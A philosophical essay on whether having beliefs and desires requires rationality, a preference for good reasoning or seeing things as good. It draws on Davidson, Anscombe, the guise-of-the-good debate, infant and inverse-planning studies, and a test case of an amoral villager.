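Daniel Dennett holds that anything has beliefs and desires if we can reliably and extensively predict its behaviour by taking what he calls the intentional stance. We work out what the thing ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and we predict that it will act sensibly on both. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring from its physics or, more easily, from its design. To predict a good chess opponent's moves, it is easier still to assume that the opponent wants to win, can see the board and will find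 the strong moves. Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact about whether something predictable in this way "really" has beliefs and desires, and he allows that even a thermostat has very thin beliefs. A complicated creature that behaves erratically may therefore fail a standard that a simple device meets.

### How much irrationality can a mind contain?

No one can be perfectly rational. Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) calculates how long it would take just to check a set of beliefs for contradictions with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. For 138 independent propositions, the table has 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A machine that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the age of the universe, and every adult has far more than 138 beliefs.

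Cherniak therefore proposed a weaker requirement. A believer must draw some of the inferences her beliefs support, remove some of the contradictions she runs into, and act on some of her desires. "Some" is vague, but the requirement excludes a creature that never does any of these things. It probably also excludes the finder with no preference for good reasoning, whose occasional sensible acts are due only to chance.

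Davidson never required perfect rationality either. Suppose the man judges that, all things considered, he should take his umbrella, but leaves it in the hall because he dislikes carrying things. His dislike is a reason to leave the umbrella, but he already weighed it in reaching his judgment. It causes him to ignore that judgment without being a reason to ignore it. Davidson thinks that such cases require us to explain some mental events by causes that are not reasons for them, and to picture the mind as several partly separate structures of beliefs and desires. A self-deceiver can then believe that he is going bald and also believe that he isn't, without accepting the contradiction that he both is and isn't, provided that he keeps the two beliefs apart. But each structure has to be fairly coherent, because otherwise there would be no beliefs to keep apart.

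Even a small mistake can make it unclear what someone believes. Dennett imagines a boy selling lemonade at 12 cents a glass who takes a quarter and gives back a dime and a penny, two cents too little. The boy may think that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that a penny is worth three cents, or he may have no definite thought that explains the mistake. We could question him, but his answers might not support any of these explanations. Dennett suspects that in such cases there is no exact fact about what the person believed.

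Other critics accept that interpretation needs a rule but think charity is the wrong one. In 1973 Richard Grandy described Paul, who arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. In the garden, out of Paul's sight, a philosopher is drinking the only martini at the party. An interpreter who maximised the number of Paul's beliefs that came out true would take him to be talking about the man in the garden, which is absurd. Grandy instead proposed a principle of humanity, under which interpreters attribute beliefs and desires whose relations to each other and to the world are as similar as possible to our own. On this principle Paul means the man in front of him, because anybody in his place would have made the same mistake about the glass. Davidson can accept much of this, since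 he also wanted interpreters to prefer attributing errors they could explain.

Stich drew a more radical conclusion from the idea that we understand people by their likeness to us. If so, rationality matters to interpretation only because we happen to be fairly rational. We easily understand a gambler who thinks that a run of reds makes black more likely, because we feel the same temptation. A creature that reasoned flawlessly by methods we could not follow might baffle us, and whether it had beliefs would then depend on who was trying to interpret it. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stich argued that such a parochial boundary between having and lacking beliefs cannot matter very much. Davidson, discussing a related worry about comparing different people's interests, answers that we have no other concept of what beliefs and desires are "really" like. Even if he is right, a limit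 on our concepts is a weak reason to deny that the creature has a mind.

In *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009), Lisa Bortolotti uses clinical cases to argue that we can make sense of believers who are not rational. A man with Capgras delusion, for example, says that an impostor has replaced his wife. He keeps saying so against overwhelming evidence, and he may never look for his real wife or call the police. Some philosophers conclude that he doesn't believe it. Bortolotti points out that ordinary people also ignore evidence, contradict themselves and fail to act on what they say, yet nobody denies that they have beliefs. She thinks delusions differ from everyday irrational beliefs mainly in degree.

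A defender of Davidson will reply that the man still has a great deal of good sense, since he knows what wives are, recognises his own kitchen and complains in grammatical sentences. The reply is fair, but it greatly weakens the rationality requirement. If so serious a delusion counts as a local lapse, then charity excludes only a mind with almost no order in it, and hardly ever rules out a particular belief as too irrational for a person to hold.

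### Conforming to rational norms without preferring them

Someone's beliefs could mostly cohere, and his acts could mostly serve his ends, without his wanting them to. Similarly, a four-year-old puts her verbs in the right place without caring about grammar or even knowing that it exists, and a planet conforms to Kepler's laws without preferring to.

A preference for good reasoning would involve more than conforming to its rules. Someone with this preference would be uncomfortable on noticing that two of his beliefs conflict, and he would rather consult a timetable than a fortune-teller about the next train, even if both were free. Many people have this preference to some extent. It is like caring about doing right, whereas merely conforming is like never stealing because one has never felt tempted.

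The principle of charity appears to establish only that believers conform to rational norms. A radical interpreter needs a pattern in what a person says and does, and she finds one whether or not the person values being rational. Davidson also extends charity to values, but this does not change the conclusion, because a person can share many of an interpreter's values without valuing consistency.

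Davidson also argues that a creature can think only if it has the concept of being mistaken by its own standards. A thinker must then be able to recognise its own mistakes, which a planet cannot do. But recognising a mistake need not involve minding it. The amoralist's epistemic counterpart would recognise his mistake and have no motivation to correct it.

There is an argument that reasoning cannot always depend on a preference for reasoning well. In 1895 Lewis Carroll wrote a dialogue in which a tortoise accepts that A is true and that B is true if A is, but refuses to accept B until Achilles adds a rule that permits the step. Achilles adds it, and the tortoise then demands another rule that permits applying the first, and so on without end. Similarly, suppose a woman could infer that it is raining only because she preferred sound inferences and saw that this one was sound. She would first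 have to infer from that preference and observation that she should draw the conclusion, and that inference would depend on another preference. To reach any conclusion, she must at some point make an inference that does not depend on such a preference.

So there could be a person who reasons well but doesn't care whether he does. He would correct his mistakes only when they kept him from getting something he wanted. His mind would be unusual, but the principle of charity gives no reason to call it impossible. The wallet finder with no preference for good reasoning is a more extreme case, because it does not even conform to rational norms. The arguments from interpretation therefore do count against it.

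### Does belief aim at truth?

Another argument against such a finder comes from the nature of belief. Bernard Williams held in "Deciding to Believe" (1970) that beliefs aim at truth. He meant partly that believing something is taking it to be true, and that a belief is faulty if it is false, while a wish or a daydream is not. He used this to explain why nobody can acquire a belief just by choosing to. If someone offers you a thousand pounds to believe that it is raining, and you can see that it isn't, you can pretend to believe it or try to get yourself hypnotised, but you can't believe it just by choosing to. You would have to regard it as a belief about the weather while knowing that you had acquired it regardless of what the weather was.

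David Velleman made the idea more precise in 2000. Someone who finds a wallet may believe that its owner lives in the next street, suppose it for the sake of argument, or imagine it while making up a story. In each case she in some sense treats the proposition as true. According to Velleman, believing it means accepting it with the aim of accepting only what is true. The aim need not be conscious, since a part of her mind that tends to form and revise beliefs in response to evidence may supply it. If he is right, the indifferent finder cannot believe that the wallet contains money, though the thought may occur to it.

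A system can fail at what it aims to do, so wishful thinking is not a decisive objection. A parent's belief that her child is unusually talented may still respond to evidence, though badly. A thought that never responded to any evidence would be harder to classify as a belief, which is one reason philosophers argue about delusions.

Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss deny that belief is by nature subject to a norm of truth. They argue that the instruction to believe only what is true cannot guide anyone in forming a belief. To apply it to whether it is raining, a person must already have an opinion about whether it is raining. They also argue that rules cannot guide all our reasoning, because applying a rule would itself take reasoning guided by a further rule, and so on without end, much as in Lewis Carroll's story of the tortoise. Defenders of the norm reply that it can guide us indirectly,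 through advice such as "look out of the window", and that a norm can apply to people whom it does not guide.

Glüer and Wikforss can accept that a belief must be at least somewhat sensitive to evidence. An organ that never had anything to do with pumping blood would not be a heart, but hearts do not try to meet a standard. Beliefs might be related to truth in a similar way. That would still count against the indifferent finder having beliefs, since its thoughts do not respond to evidence as beliefs do, but it would not show that every believer prefers truth to falsehood.

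### How infants and adults read behaviour

Some philosophers claim that interpreting a mind requires assuming that it is rational. Psychologists have asked whether people in fact make this assumption, and there is evidence that they do from early in life. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues showed one-year-olds an animation repeatedly until they got used to it, then changed the scene to see what would hold their attention.

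In the animation, a small circle jumped over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then moved the rectangle out of the way. In some trials the small circle still made its curved jump, and in others it went straight across. Infants attracted only by novelty should have looked longer at the straight path, which was new. The infants instead looked longer at the familiar jump, apparently because it no longer made sense. Other infants, who had seen the jump from the start with no obstacle in the way, looked equally long at both paths. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, report the same expectation at nine months.

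The infants need not have thought that the circle wanted anything. Csibra and Gergely compare two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only the road and the destination, while "it wanted to be on the other side" adds a state of the chicken's mind. They suggest that infants start with the first kind of explanation, in which an action makes sense if it is the most reasonable way to reach a goal in the physical circumstances. This kind of explanation fails when a boy looks for his chocolate in an empty cupboard. Once children attribute beliefs, they can make sense of his search by supposing that he thinks the chocolate is there. On this account, children learn to attribute false beliefs partly to keep treating people as rational, which is very close to what Davidson's interpreter does.

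Looking times are indirect evidence, and expecting circles to take short paths is much narrower than assuming that agents generally act sensibly. Liu and Spelke (2016) describe the idea that agents maximise rewards and minimise costs as a long-standing proposal about how people understand one another, but add that its origins remain an open question.

With adults, researchers can measure the assumption more exactly. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that we infer goals by running planning backwards. A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer starts with what someone does and asks which goal would have made it a good plan, using Bayes' rule:

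P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A goal is more probable if it was likely to begin with and if someone who had it would probably have acted this way.

In their first experiment, 16 people watched an "intelligent alien", shown as a moving dot, cross a simple maze towards one of three marked places. The animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the goal. Sometimes the wall in the maze had a gap. If the alien went round the wall when it could have gone through the gap, people thought it was less likely to be heading for a place directly beyond the gap. If it then turned towards that place anyway, they quickly changed their minds. The most successful version of the model treated this as a change of goal, which meant that both halves of the alien's odd path could be sensible. That version's predictions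 correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, compared with 0.82 for a version in which the alien kept a single goal and any detour had to be a random lapse.

A simple rule that looked only at the alien's latest movement did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.96, although it failed in cases where the earlier path mattered. When another 16 people judged the alien's earlier goals after seeing its whole path, the correlations were 0.95 for changing goals, 0.57 for a single goal and 0.91 for the simple rule. Baker and colleagues had told participants that the aliens were intelligent or that they generally moved towards the marked places. The experiments therefore show how people reason once they take something to be an agent with goals, but not that people had to see the dot that way. Still, people preferred revising the goal to giving up the assumption that the movements served one.

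### The same behaviour with opposite goals

The model in Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe's *Bayesian models of human action understanding* allows agents to be less than perfectly rational. It makes the probability of an act proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the act's value to the agent, including its costs and consequences, and β is how strongly the agent tends to choose more valuable acts.

Take two acts worth 2 and 1. If β is 1, their weights are e² and e¹, or about 7.39 and 2.72, and the better act has a probability of 7.39 ÷ 10.11, which is about 0.73. The formula also gives probabilities if β is zero or negative:

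| β | Probability of the act worth 2 | Probability of the act worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

In the row for β = 0, the finder is equally likely to take any action whatever its goal, so it is as likely to walk past the wallet as to pick it up. P(actions | goal) is therefore the same for every goal, and by Bayes' rule, the observer's beliefs about the goal don't change when she sees what the finder does. This is a mathematical version of Davidson's worry, because nothing the finder does could be evidence that it wants money rather than gravel.

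A creature that finds money might want it without anyone being able to tell. Galen Strawson imagined creatures called the Weather Watchers, who are rooted to the ground and cannot act or even try to. They hope for sunshine and are glad when it comes. If they are possible, a desire need not lead to action. But their desire for sunshine at least affects how they feel about the weather. If the creature that found money felt the same about getting money as about getting gravel, it would be hard to say what made its desire a desire for money.

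An agent with β = −1 is perverse, because it tends to choose the act it values less. If we also reverse its values, so that the acts are worth −2 and −1, it behaves exactly like the sensible agent. Multiplying each value by −1 gives 2 and 1 again, so the weights are again e² and e¹, and the first act again has a probability of 0.73. The same happens with any number of acts and any values, since (−β) × (−Q) = βQ. An observer who sees the agent choose the first act 73% of the time cannot tell whether it is sensible and values that act more, or is perverse and values it less.

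We can therefore explain the man with the umbrella in a third way. Perhaps he wants to get wet, knows that umbrellas keep rain off, and reliably does whatever will most frustrate his desires. This explanation, unlike the one in which he thinks umbrellas soak people, gives him no false beliefs. An interpreter who required only that his beliefs be true could not rule it out, so she must also assume that people's acts tend to serve their desires.

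Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result of this kind. They were concerned with AI systems that watch people to learn what they want. They describe a person as having a reward function, which gives the value of each act in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further watching would add nothing. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. If a planner and a reward function produce the behaviour, so does the reversed reward function paired with a reversed planner, which does whatever the original planner would do with the opposite rewards. The two minus signs cancel,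 as they did with β and Q, although the theorem concerns agents who always do the same thing in the same situation, not agents who choose with some probability.

Preferring the simpler explanation gives little reason to reject the perverse one, even though a perverse man seems complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure the ordinary and perverse explanations are about equally simple, because turning the first into the second adds only two minus signs to the program. Some silly explanations may be simpler still. In one, the man values nothing and just behaves as he does. In another, he values precisely the act he performs in every situation. A realistic description is probably longer because it must record the size of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can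 affect how much people will pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann call the claim that realistic descriptions are longer a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. They prove the claim about reversed goals, though the proof assumes a programming language in which adding the minus signs takes little code.

In practice, people judge what others want and when they are being foolish, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they cannot have learned these from observation alone. One of these assumptions may be like the expectation nine-month-olds have about the jumping circle. The assumptions can be useful without being exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in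 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that no realistic model of how preferences produce behaviour will be free of error, but they cite experiments in which more accurate models led to smaller mistakes about what an agent wanted.

The theorem is about what behaviour can reveal, and philosophers will disagree about whether the perverse man is a real alternative. For Davidson or Dennett, the best interpretation settles what someone wants, so a man who behaves in every way as if he likes being dry does like being dry. Someone who thinks desires are inner states can say the perverse man would feel disappointed under his umbrella, even though he smiled and said how nice it was to be out of the rain. In either case, the perverse man has to reason about the consequences of his acts as carefully as a sensible man would in order to frustrate himself so reliably.

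## Does wanting anything require seeing it as good?

An interpreter has to assume that people's acts tend to serve their desires, but this assumption does not limit what people can desire. An old view does limit it, by holding that human beings naturally lean towards the good, so that even a thief wants money because he sees something good in having it. If this view is true, and the good in question is moral, nobody could lack a preference for right over wrong.

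### Socrates, Aquinas and Kant

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks whether anyone wants bad things. Meno thinks that some people do, and that a few of them know the things are bad. Socrates asks whether these few expect the bad things to benefit or harm them. He argues that those who expect a benefit don't really know the things are bad. Anyone who expects harm must expect to be made miserable by it, and nobody wants to be miserable. Socrates concludes that nobody wants bad things, and that people who seem to want them have mistaken them for good ones.

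The *Protagoras* applies a similar idea to temptation. Most people say they sometimes know what is best and fail to do it because pleasure overcomes them. Socrates gets them to agree that pleasure is the only thing they call good. Being "overcome by pleasure" must then mean choosing a smaller good over a larger one, and he thinks only a miscalculation could explain that. A pleasure available now looks bigger than a later one, just as a nearby tree looks taller than a distant one, so the tempted person lacks skill in measuring.

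In both dialogues "good" means roughly "good for the person who gets it", so the argument in the *Meno* rules out wanting to be miserable but not wanting other people's money. Someone who keeps a lost wallet expects to benefit. Socrates thought such a person was wrong about this, because he believed that injustice damages the soul of whoever commits it. But if Socrates persuaded the finder of that, the finder would have the same kind of reason to be honest as a smoker has to quit. He would be looking after himself and might still not care about right and wrong.

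In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas agreed that the will can pursue only what a person takes to be good in some respect. He also believed that everyone has a more clearly moral endowment called synderesis, a natural disposition by which they grasp the first principles of practical reasoning, above all that we should do good and avoid evil. In his view, it also inclines us towards good and against evil. The idea came from Jerome, who had written of a spark of conscience that did not go out even in Cain. Aquinas used "conscience" to mean applying these principles to a particular act, which a person can get wrong.

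In *On Truth*, Aquinas says that no one can lose synderesis altogether, because it belongs to the nature of the soul, but he allows that people can fail to use it. Injury may stop someone from reasoning at all, and a strong passion or a bad habit may stop someone from applying the principle to what he is about to do. Aquinas knew of one people who seemed to lack part of morality, the Germans, who Julius Caesar had reported saw nothing wrong in robbery. He said that passion or bad custom had corrupted their reasoning about theft.

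Synderesis would be an innate preference, since Aquinas thinks people have it by nature. But it is hard to test for, because Aquinas can say that anyone who shows no sign of it has it and isn't using it. "Do good and avoid evil" also has little moral content until we know which things are good. Someone who finds a wallet and thinks of money as good could accept the principle and keep the wallet. Aquinas gives the principle more content by listing people's natural inclinations, which include staying alive, raising children, knowing the truth and living in society. Living in society involves not offending the people one lives among, so it brings in something like morality. But this is an additional claim about human nature, which doesn't follow from the claim that people want what they take to be good.

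Kant denied that a human being could want to do wrong because it is wrong, and his reasons also bear on amorality. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he rejects two explanations of human evil. Bodily desires are not enough to explain it, because they are not evil in themselves. A faculty of reason that had rejected the moral law would go too far, because opposition to the law would then become a motive, and a being with that motive would be a devil rather than a human being. Kant says that even the worst human being does not renounce the moral law. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he adds that no one is entirely without moral feeling, and that a person who had none would be morally dead and indistinguishable from an animal.

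The amoral finder is not a devil, because he has nothing against the moral law, or an animal, because he can plan next year's holiday. Kant would probably answer that anyone who reasons about what to do is already aware of the moral law, but this is a claim about what rational agency involves rather than about what people want.

### A saucer of mud

According to the thesis philosophers now call "the guise of the good", people see whatever they want or intend as good in some way. This is a constitutive claim, because it implies that a state of mind toward something the person did not see as good would not be a desire. Much of the modern discussion goes back to Anscombe's *Intention* (1957).

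Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for anything. We might ask whether the mud is a symbol of something, whether he finds it delightful, or whether he would just like to have something to call his own. Suppose he says no to all of these and replies that, since anything can be an object of desire, he doesn't need to say what is desirable about mud. Anscombe thinks this is nonsense. She makes a similar point about a man who asks for a pin. When we give him one, he smiles and says his want is satisfied, but then he puts the pin down and forgets about it. It is hard to see in what sense he wanted it.

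We can keep asking a person "what for?" until an answer makes the question pointless. If a man who wants mud says that it feels pleasant between his fingers, we need not ask what he wants a pleasant feeling for. Anscombe calls such an answer a desirability characterisation. She does not claim that the thing he wants must really be good. Hurley, in *Davidson's Debt to Anscombe*, quotes her comparison of wanting with judgement, in which good is the object of wanting as truth is the object of judgement. Just as people believe falsehoods that they take to be true, they can want something worthless as long as they see it "under the aspect of some good".

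Anscombe's example is less decisive than it looks, because the man only talks. Suppose instead that he walks to the river every morning to fetch mud, keeps it on a shelf, and is upset when it dries out. We might find him very strange, but we could explain and predict much of his behaviour by saying that he wants mud. Defenders of the guise of the good can reply with Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees is off, though he has no interest in hearing anything. Quinn thought this disposition gave the man no reason at all to turn on a radio. When we say he wants the radios on, we seem to mean less than when we say a thirsty man wants water. That seems right, but it may show only that some desires make more sense than others.

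### Can we want what we think is bad?

Michael Stocker's "Desiring the Bad" (1979) argues that motivation and evaluation can each occur without the other. Tired, ill or despairing people often see that doing something would be good but don't want to do it. A politician who once cared about suffering abroad may gradually stop caring about anyone outside his family, without changing his mind about how much good he could do. These cases matter to the debate over whether moral judgements motivate, but they don't contradict the guise of the good, the thesis that we see good in whatever we want, because it allows us to see good in things we don't want.

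Stocker's cases of anger, envy and self-hatred are more of a threat to the view that wanting something requires seeing it as good. He thinks that a person who feels humiliated or abandoned may want to harm someone, not necessarily the person responsible, and that the harm itself attracts him. One reply is that the angry man looks forward to the satisfaction of hurting his rival, and satisfaction is a good. But he would get no satisfaction from his rival's pain unless he already wanted the rival to suffer. Another reply is that he thinks the rival deserves it. This is often true, but it doesn't fit someone who kicks the dog after a bad day at work.

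In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan says, "Evil, be thou my good". Anscombe thought this could make sense. We can ask Satan what is good about evil, and he might answer that by choosing it he keeps his will free and refuses to submit. Velleman's "The Guise of the Good" (1992) objects that this turns Satan into a rather "sappy" lover of the good who has made a mistake. The Satan we were trying to imagine does not care about getting his values right.

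Velleman also has a theory about why the guise of the good seems plausible. Believing that the kettle is on means regarding this as true, and wanting it to be on means regarding this as something to be brought about. Philosophers then treat "to be brought about" as if it meant "good". But a small child can want milk before she has any idea of something being worth wanting. If seeing milk as good requires that idea, the child is a counterexample. If it requires only that the milk attract her, then saying she sees it as good adds nothing to saying she wants it.

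Kieran Setiya rejects the related thesis that people who act for a reason must think it a good one. In *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), he argues that a person who acts for a reason must have a view about what explains her action, but need not think that the explanation justifies it. Suppose a smoker lights a cigarette because she has a craving. She can truthfully tell us that this is why she is smoking, and add that she thinks cravings are no reason to smoke. We understand her, and she has answered Anscombe's question "why?" without saying that smoking is good in any way.

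Sergio Tenenbaum's *Appearances of the Good* (2007) defends the thesis by comparing desires with perceptual appearances. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing different ways at their ends, and one line still looks longer after we have measured both. Similarly, a cigarette can still look good to a smoker who has concluded that smoking it would not be good. A rival's pain looks good to an angry man from the point of view of his anger, even if he rejects that point of view when he is calm. This deals with most cases in which people want what they believe is bad, since the thesis no longer requires them to believe it is good.

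The comparison is imperfect, because we can describe how the longer-looking line looks without mentioning what anybody does about it, but it is harder to describe how the cigarette "looks good" without saying that the smoker feels drawn to it. Tenenbaum thinks the good is the formal aim of practical thinking, as truth is the formal aim of inquiry, and not a special feature that we detect in things. Knowing that someone aims at the good doesn't tell us which things he counts as good, just as knowing that a historian aims at truth doesn't tell us which events she thinks took place. The thesis may well be true on this reading, but an amoral person could easily satisfy it.

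### From "good in some way" to "morally good"

Suppose the guise of the good is true. The finder who keeps the wallet must then see some good in keeping it, and he does, because the cash will pay his rent. If he is an amoralist, he judges that keeping it is wrong but sees nothing good in avoiding what is wrong. If he has no moral concepts, he doesn't consider whether it is wrong. Either way, he sees good in what he wants, so the thesis could exclude him only if at least some of the good that people see in things had to be moral good.

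It is easy to slide towards this conclusion by confusing two claims:

- For everything a person wants, there is some good that the person sees in it.
- There is some good that every person sees in everything they want.

The first claim does not imply the second, just as every key can open some lock without there being one lock that every key opens. One person may see pleasure in what he wants, another safety, and a third honour. Even if the second claim were true, it would not help much, because the good that everyone sees might be pleasure.

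One of Anscombe's own examples shows how little morality the thesis requires. She describes Nazis in a trap, certain that they are about to die, one of whom sets up a mortar to kill a group of Jewish children. His reason is that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour this way. Anscombe counts this as a desirability characterisation, meaning that it explains what he sees in the act, and we can understand it while thinking the act monstrous. "Good" in this broad sense clearly also covers ordinary aims such as paying the rent.

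The finder can consistently think that his own pain is bad and not mind the wallet owner's distress. He may think only that his pain is bad for him, and he can agree that the owner's distress is bad for the owner. Consistency therefore does not require him to move from one sort of good to the other. The nature of desire does not show that he has made a mistake either, so to show that, we would need an argument about what reason requires of him.

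The guise of the good therefore conflicts with amorality only if we add another claim to it. By itself, it rules out at most a mind that wants things and sees nothing good in any of them, and philosophers who accept Stocker's or Velleman's cases will doubt that it rules out even that.

### Davidson's argument for shared values

Davidson offers a way to say more about which things a mind must value. He agreed with much of what Anscombe said about desire. Hurley points out that, for Davidson, wanting to eat something sweet partly consists in holding that doing so is desirable. But he also argued separately, from the principle of charity, that an interpreter can work out what people want only if they share many of her values.

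In a lecture of 1984, "Expressing Evaluations", Davidson starts from a person's preferences. He imagines wanting to see into the next valley and having to choose between two mountains. K1 is an easier climb but may not have the view, while K2 is harder and certain to have it. The best outcome is to climb K1 and see the valley, the worst is to climb K1 and see nothing, and climbing K2 is exactly halfway between them. We can give these outcomes the values 1, 0 and ½. If p is the probability that K1 has the view, then the expected value of climbing K1 is:

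p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A sensible climber will choose K1 if p is more than ½. So an interpreter who knows how the climber values the outcomes and sees him set off up K1 can infer that he thinks the view is more likely than not. Davidson concludes that desire is in one way more basic than belief, because we can work out what someone believes if we know enough about what he wants, but we can't do the reverse.

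The interpreter still has to find out what the person's desires are about. At first she may know only that he would rather have one sentence true than another, without knowing what either sentence means. Davidson thinks she has to look at what causes his preferences, just as she looked at the weather to interpret "Es regnet". If cold weather regularly makes him prefer one sentence to be true, and he then moves nearer to the fire, she will suppose he wants to be warm, because the cold makes her want that too. She could suppose he wants something different, but she would have no reason to choose one such guess over another.

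Davidson argues that anyone we can understand must share our "leading values", and that this is not a matter of luck. If we could never understand a creature in terms of our own beliefs and values, he says, we should conclude that it has no thoughts, rather than that its thoughts are very different from ours. He insists that he is not advising us to be sympathetic or to imagine ourselves in another person's position, since we can decide whether to follow such advice only after we have understood the person fairly well.

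"The Objectivity of Values" (1995) extends the argument to words such as "good", "wrong" and "brave". We learn these words much as we learn "lavender" or "nose", by noticing what other people apply them to. If a speaker's use of "brave" differs wildly from ours, we may decide he means something else by it. Two people can disagree about whether an act was brave only if they agree on a good deal about what bravery is, and Davidson thinks their shared criteria will then settle which of them is right. He expects people who know all the other facts and fully understand one another to agree on their basic values. He therefore holds that value judgements are true or false in much the same way as factual ones. He does not think this requires values to be located somewhere in the world, since properties such as weight and colour have no location either.

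If all this is right, and if morality is among our leading values, then we could not interpret an amoral person, and so such a person would have no mind. Several philosophers who know Davidson's work well doubt that the argument establishes this.

### Which values must we share?

Myers (2004), in *Finding Value in Davidson*, explains why the argument is attractive. Davidson had already used charity about beliefs to argue that we can't be massively mistaken about the external world. If an interpreter must be equally charitable about desires, a similar argument might answer people who doubt that there are objective values.

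Beliefs and desires may not be similar enough for the argument to work. In *Davidson on the Objectivity of Values and Reasons* (Argumenta, *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, 2017), Engel finds that it falls short of a genuine moral realism. He observes that beliefs form tighter patterns than desires do. If you believe that a cloud is passing over the sun, we can safely assume that you also believe opaque objects can block light, but if you want an ice cream, we can't assume that you want a strawberry one. Engel also finds it unclear what the "basic values" are. They might correspond to needs such as food, security and sex, or be values such as justice, equality and freedom. The difference is crucial here because an amoral person can need food and security as much as anybody.

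In *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Lillehammer accepts Davidson's theory of interpretation for the sake of argument, but thinks it secures agreement on only a limited range of values. The best candidates are fairly formal ones, such as being consistent, taking all one's evidence into account, and doing what one judges best. People can share these and still disagree irreconcilably about abortion or income tax. Communists, libertarians and the Taliban may all be said to believe in justice, but Lillehammer calls this "cold comfort" unless there is some prospect of resolving their conflict.

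Even if we share criteria for applying value terms, as Davidson claims, they may not settle every question of value. We might agree that whether to compliment somebody depends on whether it will do him good, but we still have to make a value judgment about what counts as doing him good. Our criteria may also fail to cover new cases, and two sensible people may extend them in different ways. People can even start with slightly different criteria for "justice" and still be talking about the same thing. Lillehammer concludes that many questions of value may have no determinate answer, even for people who are right about all the other facts.

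Lillehammer also finds support in Davidson, who writes in "The Interpersonal Comparison of Values" that fairness, justice and social welfare "play no favored role" when we work out what other people want. Davidson adds that the limits on how far someone's values can differ from ours are vague and don't require everyone to have any particular attitude. Lillehammer thinks that even Anscombe's collector of mud might pass Davidson's test, provided that the man's other attitudes are coherent and respond to the world in ways we recognise.

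The idea of sharing a value is also ambiguous. Lillehammer imagines two people, Harry and Andy, who might each want pickled eels for himself, or might both want Harry to have them. They can share an aversion to pain in the same two ways. Each might want his own pain to stop, or both might want Harry's pain to stop. Only the second kind of sharing has much to do with morality, but an interpreter who sees somebody snatch his hand from a hot stove relies on the first.

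Myers saw this problem in a 1995 article. According to York University's summary, he argued that a Davidsonian view of desire shows that some values must be objective and universal, but not that any must be agent-neutral. A value is agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same reason to promote it. "Each person has reason to avoid his own pain" is universal because it applies to everyone, but it gives Harry no reason to prevent Andy's pain. Myers concluded that the argument offers no particular support to the view that morality determines what people have reason to do.

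In *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Paul Hurley*, Myers has since argued that, for the argument to cover beliefs about what we have reason to do, those beliefs must answer to properties that are both normative and causal. Rain helps an interpreter because it causes people to believe it is raining. If the wrongness of an act could cause people to believe it is wrong, wrongness might help her in the same way. Many philosophers doubt that wrongness causes anything. But even if it does, somebody might fail to respond to it, just as a colour-blind person fails to respond to the difference between red and green. We have no trouble interpreting colour-blind people, because they respond to so much else.

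### Interpreting a man with no moral values

We can test Davidson's method on such a person. Suppose a radical interpreter spends a winter in a village with a man called Oskar, whose language she does not know. Oskar hates pain and cold, enjoys food and likes company, but he gives no weight to right and wrong.

Oskar says the same word when he burns his hand on the stove and when he stubs his toe, so she guesses that it means something like "that hurts". On icy days he takes the long way round the hill, and she infers that he thinks he might slip on the short way. In the evenings he goes to the inn and sits where people are playing cards, and if the inn is empty he goes home. She soon knows his words for ice, stoves, cards and most of his neighbours.

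One night two men beat a stranger outside the inn. The interpreter expects Oskar to be horrified. He looks out of the window, describes accurately what is happening, and asks whose turn it is to deal. Her prediction was wrong, but she does not have to revise her translation of anything he said. They both believe that the men are beating the stranger, though he lacks her aversion to it. Davidson himself mentions patients with severe damage to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, who notice a sudden loud noise accurately but do not react to it as unpleasant. It is still easy to say what these patients believe about the noise.

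Next she hears the villagers shout a word at the attackers, and works out that it means "wrong". Oskar may never use this word, in which case he has no opinion about what is wrong that could conflict with hers. Or he may apply it to the same acts as everyone else and not care, in which case he and the interpreter agree about which acts are wrong. Neither case involves disagreement, which is what Davidson's argument is about.

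Davidson's argument would count against the possibility of a different man, one who always called kindness wrong and cruelty right. An interpreter would have good reason to think she had mistranslated him. So Davidson may have shown that a morality can differ only so much from ours, but this is compatible with a person having no morality at all.

Oskar doesn't have to value honesty for the interpreter to understand him. She relies on what he tells her, but she only needs to work out, often enough, what he holds true. Davidson himself warns against relying too heavily on sincere assertion, which he thinks is not very common. Oskar usually tells the truth because he wants people to pass him the salt and save him a seat. When he lies about his cards, she can compare what he says with how he bets.

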